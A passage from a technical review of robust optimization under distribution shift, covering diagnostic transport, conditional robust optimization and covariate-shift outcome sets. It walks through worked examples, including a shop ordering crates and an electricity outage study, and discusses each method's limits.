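For each held-out record, the method finds the probability U that the model had given to outcomes at or below the actual one. If the model is right in every context, U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Let G(u|x) be the probability that U is at most u in context x, and let F_b be the model's cumulative distribution function. The true one is then

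$$F^*(y|x)=G\big(F_b(y|x)\,|\,x\big),$$

so learning G is enough to correct the model. The correction moves each outcome y to

$$T_x(y)=F_b^{-1}\Big(G^{-1}\big(F_b(y|x)\,|\,x\big)\,\Big|\,x\Big).$$

Suppose the shop's model spreads demand evenly between 40 and 80 crates on a 25-degree day. The shop orders 70, which covers demand with probability 3/4 under the model. If 75% of actual demands on similar days fell below the model's median of 60, then G(0.5) = 0.75. The map therefore moves 70 crates to 60, which actually covers demand three quarters of the time.

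The method applies the same map to every distribution in the ambiguity set. This moves the set's centre and changes the distance between any two outcomes to what it was before the map was applied. In the paper's worked example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1, each unit ordered costs 1, and each unit short costs 20. The original model puts all probability on 0.5, and the map moves it to 0.8. An ordinary Wasserstein ball of radius 0.015 around 0.8 leads to an order of 1 and a worst-case risk of 1. With the changed distance, 0.8 and 0.95 are 0.25 apart instead of 0.15, so the same radius allows less probability of a severe shortage. The order falls to 0.9 and the worst-case risk to 0.96.

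That 4% reduction comes from the distance alone, because both sets have the same centre. The comparison is between certificates in a constructed example, not losses under a true distribution. The new distance also cannot make every movement of probability longer. In this example, it shortens the move from 0.8 down to 0, which is harmless only because low demand does not cause shortages.

For a single numerical outcome on a bounded interval, Zhou and colleagues prove that an ambiguity set with a suitable radius contains the true conditional distribution with the chosen probability. The radius is the length of the interval times the sum of the error in G and the error from using finitely many scenarios. Both errors can go to zero, so the bias floor and the gap between the certificate and the best achievable loss disappear.

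This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the method can learn G at a single context only by assuming something about nearby contexts. If G changes at most in proportion to the change in x, one version of the method has an error of order n to the power −1/(d+2), apart from a logarithmic factor. With ten covariates, halving that error takes about 4,000 times as much data. The method therefore replaces a bias that never shrinks with an error that may shrink very slowly. It also needs held-out outcomes from the new setting, so it cannot correct a concept shift before any exist.

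### Tests of diagnostic transport

Zhou and colleagues simulated four kinds of misspecification of a normal regression model with constant variance. They trained the model on 1,000 records, used between 100 and 6,400 more for calibration, and repeated each test 100 times. Two baselines used ordinary Wasserstein balls, one with the model unchanged and the other with the model refitted on all the records. Two more used the corrected centre, one with an ordinary ball and the other with no ambiguity set.

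When only the mean had shifted, refitting eventually did about as well as diagnostic transport, because the normal model could represent the new distribution. The model could not represent a local rise in variance, a skewed distribution or a rare group of high outcomes, and the corrected methods had lower regret in all three cases. Their advantage was largest with the rare group, where 8% of outcomes at the test context lay around 0.84 and the rest around 0.33. The best order was the quantity that covers demand 95% of the time, which is about 0.83, but the best-fitting normal distribution puts it near 0.63. In this case, changing the distance also clearly improved on correcting the centre alone.

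The comparison is less realistic than it looks. To choose the radius, each robust method used 500 outcomes from the exact context of the decision. A shop with 500 past days at the same temperature could estimate the 95% quantile directly from its records, without a model. The refitted baseline also kept the same misspecified model family, whereas a firm with thousands of new records could fit a more flexible model.

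The power-cut study uses records from an Indianapolis electricity company between 2014 and 2024. Each month, the decision-maker chooses how many hours of backup to buy for each substation. Each hour bought costs 0.1, each hour of shortfall costs 1, and outages are capped at 48 hours. The original model is a gamma regression fitted to data from 2014–2016, and the test covers 92 months from January 2017. The three corrected methods had lower and steadier regret than the fixed and refitted models for most of the period, including for severe outages. Even the one with no ambiguity set had this advantage, so most of it probably came from correcting the predictions. The full method generally did at least as well as the other two.

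The study does not test the theorem, because the calibration data overlap with the training data and the radius comes from past performance rather than the formula. The solver also represents each distribution with only 24 scenarios, which by itself would add an hour to a valid radius. The test sample comes from six substations chosen to represent the rest. The confidence bands come from resampling these six, so they are weak evidence about results elsewhere.

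### Sets of outcomes instead of distributions

A set of outcomes avoids some of these difficulties, because each new case shows whether the outcome fell inside the set. Chenreddy, Bandi and Delage (2022), in *Data-Driven Conditional Robust Optimization*, solve

$$\min_z\ \max_{y\in\mathcal U(x)}\ \ell(z,y),$$

where 𝓤(x) should contain the outcome with a chosen probability, such as 0.9. The worst loss over the set is then an upper bound on the 90% quantile of the loss, known as the value-at-risk. It is not a bound on the expected loss.

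On a sunny day, high demand has probability 0.9, so the shop can use a set that contains only 60 crates. Ordering 60 then has a worst-case loss of zero within the set but an expected loss of £4, because the shop loses £40 on the one sunny day in ten that the set leaves out. If the largest possible loss M is known, the expected loss is at most (1 − α)v + αM, where v is the worst-case loss over an outcome set with coverage of at least 1 − α. Here that is 0.9 × £0 + 0.1 × £40 = £4. In rain, a set containing only 20 crates would cover just 80% of days, so the set must contain both levels of demand, and the shop again orders 50.

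Chenreddy and colleagues divide the covariates into clusters and use neural networks to learn a region of outcomes for each cluster, training the clusters and regions together. They then enlarge or shrink each region until it contains the target share of that cluster's outcomes. A bootstrap version makes the regions larger to allow for sampling error. On US stock data, the method reduced portfolio risk by up to 15% compared with robust methods that ignore covariates, when the covariates carried a strong signal about returns. This comparison measures the value of the covariates more than the value of robustness.

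Coverage within a cluster is still an average, so a region can cover 90% of the cluster's outcomes while covering a much smaller share in one part of it. Similarly, the shop could reach 90% overall by covering every sunny day but only three quarters of rainy days.

*Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) extends outcome sets to covariate shift. The method predicts the mean outcome and a typical size of error in each context, and uses these as the centre and width of a box. It then scales all the boxes by a single factor, chosen so that they cover the target share of held-out records. Records from contexts that are more common in the new setting receive more weight in this step.

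With exact weights, coverage in the new setting differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{1}{m+1}\cdot\frac{w_{\max}}{w_{\min}},$$

where m is the number of held-out records and the w's are the largest and smallest weights. With 999 records and weights between 0.1 and 10, that is 10 percentage points. The result does not require the predictions to be accurate, because poor predictions simply lead to larger boxes. It does require the weights to be right, and data without outcomes cannot supply them for an arbitrary shift. Cai and colleagues also cover label shift, provided that the distribution of covariates for each outcome stays the same. They argue that without some such structure, the training data say nothing useful about the new setting.

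A concept shift of unknown form can break an outcome set's coverage as easily as a certificate, but the failure is easier to notice. Suppose the probability of high demand in sun falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The shop's set then misses the outcome on four sunny days in ten on average. If coverage were still 90%, four or more misses in ten sunny days would occur only about 1% of the time.
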